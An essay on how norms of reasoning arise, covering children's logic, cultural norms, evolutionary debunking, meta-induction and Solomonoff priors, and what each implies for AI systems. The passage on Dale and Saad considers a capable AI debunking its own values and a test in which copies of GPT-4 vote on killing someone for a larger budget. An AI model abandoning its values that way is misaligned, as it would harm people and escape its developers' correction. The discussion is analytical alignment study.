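An argument is valid if its conclusion would have to be true whenever its premises were, so a valid argument can consist entirely of false claims. One example is "Mice are bigger than dogs, and dogs are bigger than elephants, so mice are bigger than elephants." In experiments that Moshman published with Bridget Franks in 1986, nine- and ten-year-olds generally failed to separate validity from truth, even with help. Twelve- and thirteen-year-olds could often do it, at least once someone had explained the difference. Children rely on valid arguments years earlier, so they seem to follow some rules of logic well before they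 can use them to criticise anyone's reasoning.

Moshman, much like Piaget, thinks that children get from one to the other by reflecting on the inferences they already make. The experiments are consistent with this, but schooling could also explain the results. Twelve-year-olds have spent several more years at school than nine-year-olds, and teachers often tell children that their arguments don't work.

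### Norms learned from a culture

Faucher, Mallon and colleagues (2002), in *The baby in the lab-coat*, argue that norms of inquiry mostly come from other people. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the theory theory is right about young children, but deny that scientists are just big children. They ask why modern science is only about 500 years old if everyone is born with the devices that scientists use. Gopnik answers that telescopes, better communications and more leisure suddenly gave some adults as much new evidence as babies get. Faucher and colleagues reply that China had advanced instruments, good communications and leisured scholars well before then, but modern science did not begin there. They think that modern science in Europe also required new norms.

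One such norm was that people who want to understand nature should look at it instead of reading Aristotle. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, took a version of this as its motto. Its members still had to rely on one another's reports, and they trusted gentlemen more than they trusted other people. Robert Boyle rejected what common divers told him about water pressure when it contradicted his theory, but he tried to accommodate gentlemen whose reports about icebergs were just as awkward for him.

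Reasoning also seems to vary between cultures today. Faucher and colleagues describe a study in which Americans who read a strong argument for funding a scientific project and a weak argument against it favoured the project more than Americans who read only the strong argument. Koreans who read both arguments favoured it less, which seems more sensible. But in another study, Koreans were more inclined than Americans to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was plausible. The differences fade in Asian families that have lived in America for several generations, so they are probably not genetic. All of these studies tested adults, so they don't show when the differences appear.

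Variation of this kind makes it less likely that people's norms of inquiry are all inborn, but it does not show that there are no right answers. Boyle's rule was a bad one for learning about water pressure, since divers knew more about being underwater than gentlemen did.

Faucher and colleagues add that children do not seem to choose their norms by weighing evidence for them. An anthropologist can learn which norms a community follows without adopting any of them, but children who grow up there usually do adopt them. Learning what the norms are therefore cannot fully explain why children adopt them.

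In *Rational Rules* (2021), Shaun Nichols, a co-author of *The baby in the lab-coat*, argues that people learn norms by inferring rules from examples, much as a good statistician would. Suppose a girl has often heard adults scold people for dropping litter, but never for walking past litter that someone else dropped. The adults might be enforcing a narrow rule against dropping litter or a wider rule against leaving it on the ground. If they were enforcing the wider rule, she would probably have heard people scolded for walking past, so her evidence favours the narrow one.

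Nichols is mainly interested in moral rules, but people could learn norms of reasoning in the same way. If teachers complain about conclusions based on three cases but never about conclusions based on three thousand, a student can infer a rule about sample size that nobody has stated. People can learn bad rules just as well this way. For example, an apprentice of Boyle's could have inferred, by sound statistical reasoning, that people should discount what divers say.

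Teaching also cannot be the original source of norms. If every scientist learned from an earlier one to look at nature, it is hard to see how the first one learned it. Faucher and colleagues suggest that historical accidents played a large part. Some early advocates of studying nature literally thought of nature as a better book than Aristotle's because God had written it. Few scientists would now defend the norm that way. Somebody must have found better reasons for it, and that step looks most like discovery.

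### What this means for machines

If children are born with their norms, then a machine's designers have to supply the equivalent, as BACON's did, though they could supply very little. Luo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who advises researchers to build in only general methods for finding out about things like space and objects, rather than ideas about them. This is close to the theory theory's picture of a baby, except that Sutton would leave out the inborn theories. Children got their methods through natural selection, but someone has to choose a machine's, and a machine that used its methods to learn about space would not learn from doing so whether the methods were good.

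If children learn their norms from other people, a machine that learns the same way will inherit its teachers' norms. Language models already do this, since they learn from people's writing and ratings. A model trained only on the letters of the early Royal Society, for example, would probably pick up its members' distrust of divers.

Children are therefore a precedent for discovery only if they work out some of their norms by reflection. Glymour's essay has the most concrete suggestion of how a machine might do something similar, although he was writing about causes. When his daughter was a baby and cried at night, the lights came on and then a parent arrived. Both happened because a parent had woken up, so the lights did not cause the parent to come. Once you know that a parent is awake, you learn nothing more from the lights about whether one is coming. This follows from the Markov condition,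 which is roughly the principle that once you know a thing's direct causes, nothing else except its own effects gives you further information about it. A reasoner can use this principle to rule out some causal theories just by observing which things occur together.

Glymour says that a learner could discover the Markov condition from experience if the things it observed had no hidden common causes and it could directly change anything it liked. It could find out what causes what by experiment, then check whether the Markov condition would have led it to the same conclusions. He doubts that a baby's world meets these conditions. The world of a machine living in a simulation might, but only if its designers built the simulation that way.

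Such a machine would have learned a rule of inference that nobody taught it. The rule would be hypothetical, applying to reasoners who want accurate beliefs about causes. It might also differ from what people teach. Glymour argues that reliable inquiry has little to do with philosophers' views about rationality. His example is ignoring base rates, which means forgetting how common something is when judging whether a case is an instance of it. He points out that this usually does no harm when there is enough data, although it is an error according to textbooks.

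Luo and colleagues think machines should copy a different thing from children, their core knowledge. This is the basic grasp of objects, actions, numbers, space and social relations that babies seem to have before they acquire harder skills. In tests they cite, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was nearly as good as people at understanding intentions but failed at working out how things look from someone else's position, which children can do by about three. Later models may have different weaknesses. Luo and colleagues propose giving future models core knowledge through large amounts of artificial training data. This knowledge is about the world, so a machine that had it might do as well as the four-year-olds did with the magnets but would understand no better than they did why one ought to change one's mind.

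Reflection also depends on tendencies the reasoner already has. A child who says that a row of coins has more in it after being spread out, then sees that nobody has added any, will reconsider only if she already tends to try to resolve conflicts between her beliefs. Designers would have to give a machine a similar tendency. The machine could still make discoveries, because a reasoner can rely on a few rules while it works out others.

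It is hard to tell whether children discover how to reason well or learn it from others. The twelve-year-olds Moshman studied might have learned to judge arguments by reflecting on their own inferences or by listening to their teachers, and researchers cannot easily keep children away from people who argue. The same problem arises with today's language models, because their training data includes criticism of people's reasoning. If a machine trained without any such criticism began to criticise its own reasoning, that would be better evidence of discovery than children can provide.

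## Natural selection and the rules of reasoning

If children are born with some rules of reasoning, those rules came from natural selection, which has no aims and cannot reason. If selection nevertheless produced rules that creatures ought to follow, a machine could presumably arrive at such rules through an equally undirected process. But selection preserves habits that help creatures leave more descendants, whether or not those habits are good ways to reason.

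### Cooper's claim that logic comes from biology

William Cooper argues in *The Evolution of Reason* (2001) that the laws of logic are consequences of the laws of evolution. Most people who connect the two assume instead that the laws of logic came first, and that animals which ignored them tended to die. In the first chapter, Cooper compares this usual view to Ptolemy's mistake of putting a motionless Earth at the centre of the heavens.

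In *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, Miller (2009) explains the claim with Cooper's comparison between reasoning and flying. To explain how birds fly, we need both aerodynamics, which explains how flight is possible, and evolutionary theory, which explains how birds got their wings. Cooper thinks evolutionary theory alone is enough to explain reasoning, because there are no separate laws of logic corresponding to the laws of aerodynamics.

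He argues for this in stages. He derives decision theory from the theory of how organisms grow, behave and reproduce. He then derives probability theory from decision theory, deductive logic from probability theory, and mathematics from logic.

Miller illustrates the first stage with a population of animals, only some of which have shells. When a predator finds them, some dig and others run. A biologist who knows what proportion of each kind gets caught can calculate which combination of body and behaviour will take over. A smuggler choosing between a speedboat and a dinghy, and between bluffing and fleeing if the coastguard becomes suspicious, can calculate his best plan in the same way, using the value of each outcome to him in place of the number of surviving offspring. Cooper concludes that selection eventually produced creatures, including humans, that choose by weighing values and probabilities.

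The next stage uses a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. If someone's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a set of probabilities and values according to which they always prefer the option with the higher expected value. We can therefore work out people's probabilities from their choices. Cooper then defines logical consequence in terms of probability. A conclusion follows from premises if, for any probability below 1, making the premises probable enough guarantees that the conclusion is at least that probable. For example, "it is a tiger" and "if it is a tiger, it bites" together imply "it bites". If each premise has a probability of at least 99%, the conclusion has a probability of at least 98%.

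Miller objects that this derivation of logic is circular. Standard probability theory applies to sentences that we can already combine with "and" and "not", and it gives the same probability to any two sentences that imply each other. So Cooper derives from probability theory only the logic that was already in it. Other versions of the theory assume less, but Miller leaves open whether they would suit Cooper's purpose.

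Miller also denies that rational people decide by multiplying values and probabilities. Like Karl Popper, he thinks they guess at the best course of action, look for mistakes and try again. Most decision theorists would reject this view, so his objection is less damaging than the charge of circularity.

Even a successful derivation might not show that logic came from evolution. The blog post *Reducing logic* (2004) points out that one might also derive logic from models unrelated to evolution. It adds that our ancestors needed to understand food, mates and predators, and that their minds did not have to work the same way as the process that produced them.

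### Good years and bad years

According to *The Evolution of Reason*, some acceptable evolutionary models yield logics that differ considerably from standard logic. Anyone hoping to learn from evolution how to reason would then have to decide which model to use. A simple example shows that the same problem arises for decisions.

In a hypothetical species, each member reproduces asexually once a year and then dies. Each year is good or bad for the whole species, with equal probability. Members of type A leave an average of 4 offspring in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, while members of type B average 1.6 in either.

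A member of type A can expect 2.25 offspring, which is the arithmetic mean of 4 and 0.5. But populations grow by multiplication. A good year and a bad year together multiply the As by 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is a geometric mean of about 1.41 per year. The Bs multiply by 1.6 each year, so they eventually take over. After five good years and five bad ones, a single A has 32 descendants and a single B has about 110.

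An A still has more expected descendants than a B, about 3,325 (2.25¹⁰) after ten years compared with 110. But nearly a third of that 3,325 comes from the one chance in 1,024 that all ten years are good, in which case an A would have over a million descendants. The As have about a 38% chance of being ahead after ten years, and about a 14% chance after a hundred.

This result depends on all the As having good and bad years together. If each A's luck were independent, about half of a large population of As would do well every year, so the type would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and beat the Bs. Each individual A would still face the same odds as before. The two cases are therefore identical in decision theory if only an individual's own number of offspring matters, but selection favours B when the As share their luck and A when they don't.

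Selection can even favour behaviour that breaks a textbook axiom, independence, which implies that if you prefer one option to another, you should also prefer it to tossing a coin between them. Suppose luck is shared again, and a third type appears whose members each toss a coin every year to decide whether to behave like an A or a B.

| Type | Offspring in a good year | Offspring in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Long-run growth per year |
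|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.41 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Coin-tossers | 2.8 | 1.05 | 1.925 | 1.71 |

The coin-tossers outgrow both other types. If the best option is the one selection favours, then tossing a coin between A and B is better than either, which the axiom rules out.

One can defend the coin-tossers by redefining success as an individual's share of the next generation. An extra offspring then counts for more in a bad year, when everyone else has fewer. The mixture that grows fastest is one in which each member behaves like an A about 39% of the time. In a population of such members, behaving like an A and behaving like a B give the same expected share, so choosing between them at random doesn't lower that share and breaks no axiom.

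A biological explanation of why each type spreads or dies out cannot establish whether a person should want many offspring, a large share of the next generation, or no offspring at all. Calling the coin-tossers rational or irrational therefore requires a further premise about what they ought to be trying to achieve.

### How selection could have made us good at logic

Schechter, in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, makes a more modest claim than Cooper. He assumes that the laws of logic do not depend on us and that standard logic is at least roughly correct, and he asks how people came to be reliable about it. Nobody can see that an argument is valid the way they can see that a leaf is green, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if our rules of deduction just happened to be good.

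Schechter thinks that our ancestors survived partly because they reasoned well. If they knew that a predator was in one of two groves, and not in the far one, it helped to conclude that the predator was in the near one. Schechter thinks deduction is useful, even though the conclusion adds no information to the premises, because it puts that information into a form that people can act on. Someone who knows that a glass of water is either here or over there, and also knows that it is not here, will not go over there until they put the two facts together.

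It is harder to explain why our rules work for every subject, since our ancestors gained nothing by reasoning correctly about, for example, the geology of Mars. Schechter suggests that this generality is a by-product of selection for rules that worked for everyday matters and took little effort to store and use. A rule limited to everyday matters would need an extra condition, so the fully general rule was easier to store and use.

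Schechter claims only that some explanation like this is plausible. Even if his is correct in every detail, it starts from the premise that our rules are reliable. George (2005), in *Are logical inferences hardwired into our brains?*, makes a similar point. In his example, a tiger is nearby, and if a tiger is nearby, it is best to run. People who cannot infer from this that it is best to run are less likely to have children. But George says that this does not justify the inference, because he assumed it was correct to tell the story. Someone who did not already know which rules were reliable could not find out just by learning which had survived, since useful but unreliable rules can survive too.

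### The debunking argument

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab grows there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts this example from the philosopher Richard Joyce to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. According to debunkers, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values regardless of whether they were correct, so we are not justified in holding them.

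Sharon Street gave a well-known evolutionary argument against realism about value in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Realists can say selection had nothing to do with independent truths about value, but then it would be a matter of luck if our values matched those truths. Or they can say selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths. Street thinks this is bad science, because people who care for their children tend to leave more descendants whether or not caring for children is valuable.

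Critics replied that Street's argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief, a result they considered absurd. Street accepted and defended this consequence, according to the lecture notes *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011). In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), she notes that all the tigers anyone has encountered were carnivorous. We take this as a reason to believe that the next tiger will be too, and she asks whether it would be a reason regardless of our attitudes.

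Street separates the claim that a fact makes a conclusion more likely from the claim that it is therefore a reason to believe the conclusion. In her example, Ben agrees that conditions on the moon make intelligent life there unlikely, but he thinks that the only good reason to believe something is that it is amusing, and he says that there is intelligent life on the moon. If part of believing something is treating whatever bears on its truth as a reason for or against it, then Ben does not really believe what he says. In that case, no believer could be badly wrong about this norm, and Street concludes that it depends on believers' attitudes. Realists can reject this account of belief, but then they have to explain how selection led us to truths about reasons that don't depend on our attitudes.

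According to the lecture notes, the first part of this argument contains a mistake. Ben might ignore evidence about the moon but respond to evidence about what counts as a reason. He could then have a genuine but false belief that conditions on the moon are no reason to doubt that anyone lives there. So people can be wrong about reasons even if an account of belief like Street's is correct. Realists can accept such an account and remain realists, but they still have to answer the debunking argument.

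Defenders of epistemic norms can reply that debunkers rely on the faculties they attack. To show that selection shaped our minds, debunkers must draw conclusions from fossils, genes and animal behaviour, which requires norms of belief. Debunking all epistemic norms would therefore leave nothing to support the biology, a problem that debunkers of morality avoid because they can do biology without making moral judgements. Katzke reports that the philosopher Katia Vavova thinks even the argument against values must lead to scepticism about everything, though Katzke believes that debunkers can answer her.

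The blog post *moral lottery* (2011) quotes a related reply by Derek Parfit. If a despot ordered us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time, we could not do it, but that would not show that the clock was wrong. Similarly, nobody could show that natural selection gave us true normative beliefs without assuming that some normative beliefs are true.

Parfit is right that failing an impossible test proves nothing. But people can usually check one clock against another, whereas selection produced all our basic ways of reasoning, so we have no independent one to check them against. Philosophers call using a method to support its own reliability epistemic circularity. We can avoid it when we check one rule, but probably not when we check all of them together.

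Another reply is that true beliefs usually help creatures to survive. Street's paper opens with Quine's remark that creatures that keep drawing bad conclusions from experience show "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". The philosopher Stephen Stich, whose objections Schechter discusses, answers that survival depends on more than accuracy. Suppose an animal loses one unit of energy by fleeing and a thousand by being caught. It does best to flee from any noise with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming from a predator. If one noise in a hundred comes from a predator, and the animal believes a predator is near each time it flees, 99 out of 100 of these beliefs will be false.

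Schechter agrees that selection does not always favour the most accurate mechanism, but thinks deduction is an exception. We use it for all sorts of subjects, so there is no obvious reason for it to err consistently on the side of caution, and making it slightly unreliable would save no effort. Deduction is too slow for escaping predators but well suited to long-term planning, where mistakes have serious consequences and there is time to think.

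This makes it plausible that our rules of deduction are reliable, but our habits of induction are less secure. *Reducing logic*, for example, describes people as born essentialists, who assume that each kind of thing has a hidden nature. That assumption is useful for judging which berries are poisonous, but it misled people about species for centuries. Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, notes that many philosophers are fairly confident that evolution explains why perception is reliable but doubt that it could do the same for moral belief.

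Some realists, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that our minds needed to track independent truths about reasons. Mähringer (2023), in *Reason monolithism*, argues that Scanlon must then assume that the faculty of reason could only have taken one form, and that this assumption is scientifically implausible.

The usefulness of true belief does not fully answer Street either. Selection may have given us a good sense of what makes a conclusion likely, but an animal could have that sense even if no norm required it to believe what is likely. This hardly matters for a hypothetical norm that applies only to those who want to be right, because it is enough that the method works. Selection may well have produced creatures that follow many norms of this kind. It is much harder to explain how selection could have led anyone to a categorical norm.

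### Training as a form of selection

Training a machine resembles natural selection in some ways. Developers adjust a model to raise its score without having to know in advance which rules of reasoning will result. But natural selection works by sorting individuals, which Schechter compares to rolling many sets of dice and throwing away every set that does not come up all sixes. This explains why all the remaining sets show sixes, but not why any particular set came up that way. Training usually changes a single model, so it can help explain why that particular model reasons as it does.

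Developers also choose how a model is scored, and their choice affects which rules succeed. If they add up a model's points over many separate tasks, training will favour gambles like type A's. If the winnings from each round are the stake for the next, and the developers reward steady growth, training will favour type B's caution.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that natural selection made humans intelligent because intelligence helped them reproduce, and that the ability to do philosophy came with it. Holding the correct theory of time, for example, did not help anyone have more children. He expects machines to end up better at philosophy than humans, because developers will probably train for philosophical ability more directly than evolution selected for it.

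The argument assumes that humans have some philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog says he knows, for example, that stars continue to exist after they move beyond the visible universe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with the appearance of age. Few people would disagree, although no observation could verify either claim. But we seem to reach these conclusions with the same norms that we use for ordinary objects. The examples are evidence that those norms can extend beyond what we can check, much as Schechter's rules of deduction extend to Mars, but not that humans can work out which norms are right when people's norms conflict.

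Schechter's account also suggests that the analogy with machines is strongest where the simplest rule that succeeds in training is also correct for everything else, because a machine could then acquire the correct rule as a by-product. This is likely for deduction. It is less likely for decisions about a tiny chance of an enormous gain, because several simple rules agree about everyday choices but disagree about these decisions, so success in everyday choices would not determine which rule the machine should follow.

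Dale and Saad give another reason for caution in discussing the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on the right values. If natural selection distorted human values, developers who pass those values on to machines may be passing on mistakes. Dale and Saad are writing about values rather than norms of belief, but the same could happen with the habits of reasoning that models learn from people's writing. Bentham's Bulldog regards this inheritance as an advantage, since a machine that could not feel pain might still learn from people that pain is bad. A debunker would reply that the machine's belief came from the same unreliable source as people's own.

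A capable machine might also apply the debunking argument to itself. Dale and Saad point out that it would know humans helped shape its values and often influence one another's values in ways that have little to do with the truth. It could reason similarly about its norms of belief. It would then face the same problem as human debunkers, because it would have to use those norms to assess the argument.

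Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent machines from considering debunking arguments. Removing the principles about evidence that these arguments depend on would probably damage the machines' reasoning about other subjects. Developers could instead train machines to respond well to the arguments, but someone would have to decide which responses are good.

Bentham's Bulldog is fairly hopeful about this kind of training. He proposes testing methods on questions whose answers we can check. He also suggests that human philosophers grade machines on the quality of their reasoning, that the better machines grade the next generation, and so on. This second proposal depends on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Dale and Saad accept that judging can be easier than doing, and mention a model that learned to do a backflip from people's comparisons of its attempts.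 But they note that experts disagree about how to respond to debunking arguments, and that each argument raises questions in ethics, epistemology and the philosophy of science that are hard to separate. On present evidence, their pessimism seems better founded, because the grading has to start with people who can tell good responses from bad ones, and philosophers have not agreed on which responses are good.

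Because of this uncertainty, Dale and Saad want machines to err towards changing their values too little. They suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. To test the idea, developers might give three copies of GPT-4 different moral theories and show them invented evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to any moral facts. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted against the killing.

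Caution of this kind may be sensible, since a powerful machine that abandoned good values could do irreversible harm. The animal that fled from harmless noises was cautious for the same reason, to avoid harmful mistakes. But a machine that is slow to change its values will keep bad ones as well as good ones, so its slowness is no evidence that they are correct.

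## Choosing methods of inference by their record

Developers could keep the habits of reasoning that give AI systems the most accurate answers, whereas natural selection kept those that helped creatures leave descendants. Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, proposes selecting whole sets of rules for forming beliefs by their accuracy. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan for getting AIs to do philosophy.

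Developers would train several extremely capable AIs, each with its own "epistemic constitution". One might give intuitions a lot of weight and another very little. They might also differ in how they weigh simplicity against fit with the data, or in whether they trust intuitions about particular cases more than intuitions about general principles. The AIs would then answer questions in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, where people can check the answers. Finally, people would trust the AIs that did best to answer questions where nobody can check the answers, such as those in ethics.

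### How to weight methods by past success

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz defends a precise version of the first half of this plan in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). Hume's problem is that we expect the future to resemble the past because it has done so before, but this reasoning already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Schurz accepts that nobody can prove that a particular method of prediction will succeed, but he argues that we can prove something about meta-induction, the policy of relying on whichever available methods have predicted best so far.

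The proof comes from machine learning. Suppose ten methods each give a probability of rain every day for 1,000 days. A method's loss for the day is the gap between its forecast and what happens, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0, so a forecast of 0.7 loses 0.3 if it rains. An algorithm called the exponentially weighted forecaster combines the methods as follows:

1. Give every method a weight of 1.
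2. Each day, forecast the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.
3. Once the outcome is known, multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a fixed number that controls how fast the weights change.
4. Use the new weights the next day.

For m methods and n rounds, a good choice of η is √(8 ln m / n), which here is about 0.136. If one method loses an average of 0.1 a day for the first 100 days and another loses 0.3, the second has lost 20 points more, and its weight is about a fifteenth of the first's. (If the loss were the negative logarithm of the probability that a method gave to the actual outcome, and η were 1, step 3 would be Bayes's rule.)

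The theorem applies to any convex loss between 0 and 1. A loss is convex if the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average loss of the separate forecasts. With m methods and n days, the forecaster's average daily loss exceeds that of the best method by at most √(ln m / (2n)), whatever the weather. With ten methods and 1,000 days, that is about 0.034.

The proof bounds the total weight of all the methods from below and above. Let L be the forecaster's total loss and L* the best method's. At the end, the total weight is at least the best method's own weight, e^(−ηL*). But the total shrinks whenever the forecaster does badly, because the forecaster does badly only when methods with a lot of weight do. Convexity and a standard inequality imply that the total, which starts at m, ends no higher than m × e^(−ηL + nη²/8). Combining the two bounds gives L − L* ≤ (ln m)/η + nη/8. In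 the example, each term on the right is about 17, so over 1,000 days the forecaster loses at most 34 points more than the best method.

The argument doesn't assume that the weather has a pattern, and the limit holds even if an opponent who knows the algorithm controls the weather. But it does depend on convexity. If the forecaster had to say either "rain" or "dry", the opponent could make it wrong every day, while either "always rain" or "always dry" would be right at least half the time. Averaging avoids this, because a forecast of 0.5 never loses more than 0.5. The forecaster also needs to know the number of rounds in advance, unless it adjusts η as it goes, which roughly doubles the limit.

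### What the theorem leaves open

The best available method may still be bad. If the ten methods belong to ten astrologers who each lose 0.5 a day, the theorem guarantees only a loss of at most 0.534, and anyone could do better by forecasting 0.5 every day.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a successful method will keep succeeding. Suppose there are two methods. One is exactly right for 500 days and exactly wrong for the next 500, and the other does the reverse. The forecaster soon trusts the first method and loses about 10 points in the first half, but then trusts it for too long and loses about 491 in the second. This is consistent with the theorem, because each method loses 500 points overall. Someone who followed the first method for 500 days and then switched to the second would have lost nothing.

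As in training, the developers' choice of loss can change which method wins. Consider days with a 70% chance of rain, when one method forecasts 0.7 and another exaggerates and forecasts 1. If the loss is the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), the first method loses 0.42 on average and the second only 0.3. If the developers square each gap, the first loses 0.21 and the second still loses 0.3. Both losses are convex, so the theorem holds for both, but only the squared loss rewards forecasting the true probability.

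Schurz claims that meta-induction is the best policy open to us, not that it is reliable. He then argues that ordinary scientific induction has a better record than astrology or guessing, so meta-induction favours it and gives us a non-circular reason to use it. In "The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction" (2020), Tom Sterkenburg thinks this argument comes close to succeeding, but he points out that justifying a policy of using induction is different from justifying any particular prediction. The guarantee about 1,000 days may not help someone decide whether to take an umbrella tomorrow.

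### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert published the no-free-lunch theorems about learning algorithms. Roughly, if every possible world is equally likely, no method of prediction is better on average than any other.

There are eight possible sequences of three bits. Someone sees the first two bits and has to predict the third. The method "repeat" predicts that the third bit will match the second, and "switch" predicts that it won't. A third method, "record", uses whichever of these would have correctly predicted the second bit from the first.

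| Sequence | Repeat | Switch | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | right |
| 001 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 010 | wrong | right | right |
| 011 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right | right |
| 110 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 111 | right | wrong | right |

Each method is right about four of the eight sequences, and so is the perverse method of using whichever rule has just failed. If the sequences are all equally likely, past success is no guide to which method will be right.

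This is consistent with the theorem about the weighted forecaster. In most long sequences of random bits, none of the ten methods does much better than chance, so the forecaster can do almost as well as the best of them without doing much better than chance itself.

Schurz replies that treating all sequences as equally likely is not neutral, because it amounts to being certain that the bits behave like tosses of a fair coin, in which case past bits cannot help predict the next one. If the bits instead come from a coin that may be biased, and every degree of bias is equally likely, then 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sequences have 1/12 each. "Repeat" and "record" then each have a two-in-three chance of being right, and "switch" has a one-in-three chance.

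This is also an assumption, and we cannot tell from the bits which assumption to start with. But Schurz can say that weighting methods by their record risks little. If the world has no pattern that any of the ten methods can find, the policy does at most 0.034 a round worse than the best of them. If one of the methods predicts the world well, the policy predicts it nearly as well.

### Grue, and who gets into the contest

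Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) contains a more awkward puzzle. Something is "grue" if it is examined before 2031 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2031 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so a method that predicts the next emerald will be green and one that predicts it will be grue both have perfect records. But for an emerald dug up in 2031, the first method will predict green and the second will predict blue, and we cannot use their records to decide which to trust.

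The weighted forecaster handles one such rival quite well. It gives the two methods equal weight until 2031, makes some poor forecasts, and then shifts towards the one that turns out to be right. It can also handle many rivals, because the limit depends on the logarithm of their number. With 1,000 rounds and 1,000 grue-like methods, each predicting a colour change at a different round, the limit is still only about 0.059.

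But there are far more than 1,000 possible methods. If each round has two possible outcomes, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of predicting 1,000 rounds in advance. Entering all of them in the contest raises the limit to about 0.59, which is worse than the 0.5 anyone can guarantee by always forecasting 0.5. So someone has to exclude most of the possible methods, or give them less weight, before any of them has a record.

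Goodman argues that we can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on the language we start with. Suppose something is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before 2031, or if it is green and nobody does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". They would say that something is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2031, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

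Goodman preferred "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions. He called such words entrenched. A language model would probably inherit this preference from people's writing.

Goodman's problem applies to meta-induction too. A rule that trusts successful methods until 2031, and unsuccessful ones afterwards, has exactly the same record as meta-induction. Schurz has a good reply. The theorem holds for rounds after 2031 as well as before, and the rule that changes has no such theorem. This gives us a reason to prefer meta-induction that doesn't depend on its record.

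### Solomonoff's starting weights

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff suggested a principled way to decide which candidate rules to compare. His system considers every pattern that a computer program could generate, and gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in its length. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with 1/1,024 as much weight. No real computer could run this system in full, but many researchers regard it as an ideal for prediction.

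The length of a program depends on the programming language (technically, the reference machine). In most languages the shortest program for "always green" is shorter than any for "grue", but in a language with "grue" and "bleen" built in, the shortest program for "grue" would be shorter. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other if it has a translation program, so the length of the shortest program for a rule differs between two machines by no more than the length of the translator. But there is no limit on how long the translator can be. If it is 100 bits long, a rule might have 2¹⁰⁰ times as much starting weight on one machine as on the other.

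This is less serious for prediction than it sounds. Each observation that is twice as likely under the right program as under a rival offsets one bit of the rival's advantage, so 100 such observations cancel a 100-bit advantage. A reasoner with an odd language still learns, but later than others.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter's "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (2015) shows that a learner with bad starting weights may never correct them if it also has to act. The paper studies AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which uses starting weights like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines on which AIXI begins almost certain that departing from a particular policy will end all reward forever. If the policy is to sit still, and sitting still earns a small reward, AIXI will never move, so it will never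 see evidence that moving is safe. A weather forecaster, by contrast, sees whether it rains regardless of the forecast.

Leike and Hutter also examined a popular standard of success, Pareto optimality. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They proved that when every computable environment is included, every policy meets this standard, even one that does nothing.

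The natural reply is to use a simple reference machine with nothing like "grue" built in. But judging a machine's simplicity seems to require another machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this problem by favouring machines that other machines can easily simulate, but he proved that this method gives no stable ranking over all machines. Another reply is that an agent can experiment regularly. That would free AIXI from a false belief about hell, but it would be disastrous if the belief were true.

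Shulman's contest mostly avoids the problem about action, because people would tell every AI the answers regardless of what it had predicted. The problem would return if each AI chose its own experiments, as a scientist does. In either case, the results would still depend on the starting weights, so somebody's prior would influence which constitution came out ahead after any limited number of questions.

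### Checking the record

Whoever scores the forecasts has to know whether it rained. They look out of the window or read an instrument, and later they rely on their memory or notes. William Alston argued in "Epistemic Circularity" (1986) that we cannot establish that our basic sources of belief are reliable without relying on them. I might list all the occasions when I seemed to see rain and it was raining, but I know it was raining only because I, or other people, perceived it.

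Alston argues that such a list cannot settle a dispute, because a fortune-teller could support her crystal ball in the same way, by consulting it to find out whether its earlier messages were true. His objection is not that the argument assumes its conclusion, since "Perception is reliable" is not one of the premises. If perception is in fact reliable, the list could even justify someone in believing so.

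Some very bad methods can support themselves like this. A counter-inductivist expects whatever has happened most often to stop happening. His method has nearly always failed, and he takes this as strong evidence that it will work next time.

Schurz has a partial answer. The proof about the weighted forecaster uses only mathematics, so someone can accept it without already trusting induction, and the counter-inductivist cannot produce a similar proof. But it would not persuade someone who doubted deduction, like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, and it takes the losses as given, when somebody has to observe them.

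Alston answered on practical grounds that, because we cannot step outside all our established practices, it is reasonable to keep using those that fit together and do not produce massive contradictions. This is a weak requirement, but methods can fail it. A crystal ball that gives two conflicting accounts of yesterday's weather has a problem even by its own standards. The circularity may not matter much for Shulman's purposes. Someone who already trusts thermometers and proofs can use them to discover that one way of weighing evidence gives better forecasts than another, which is a hypothetical norm for people who want accurate forecasts.

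### From checkable questions to the rest

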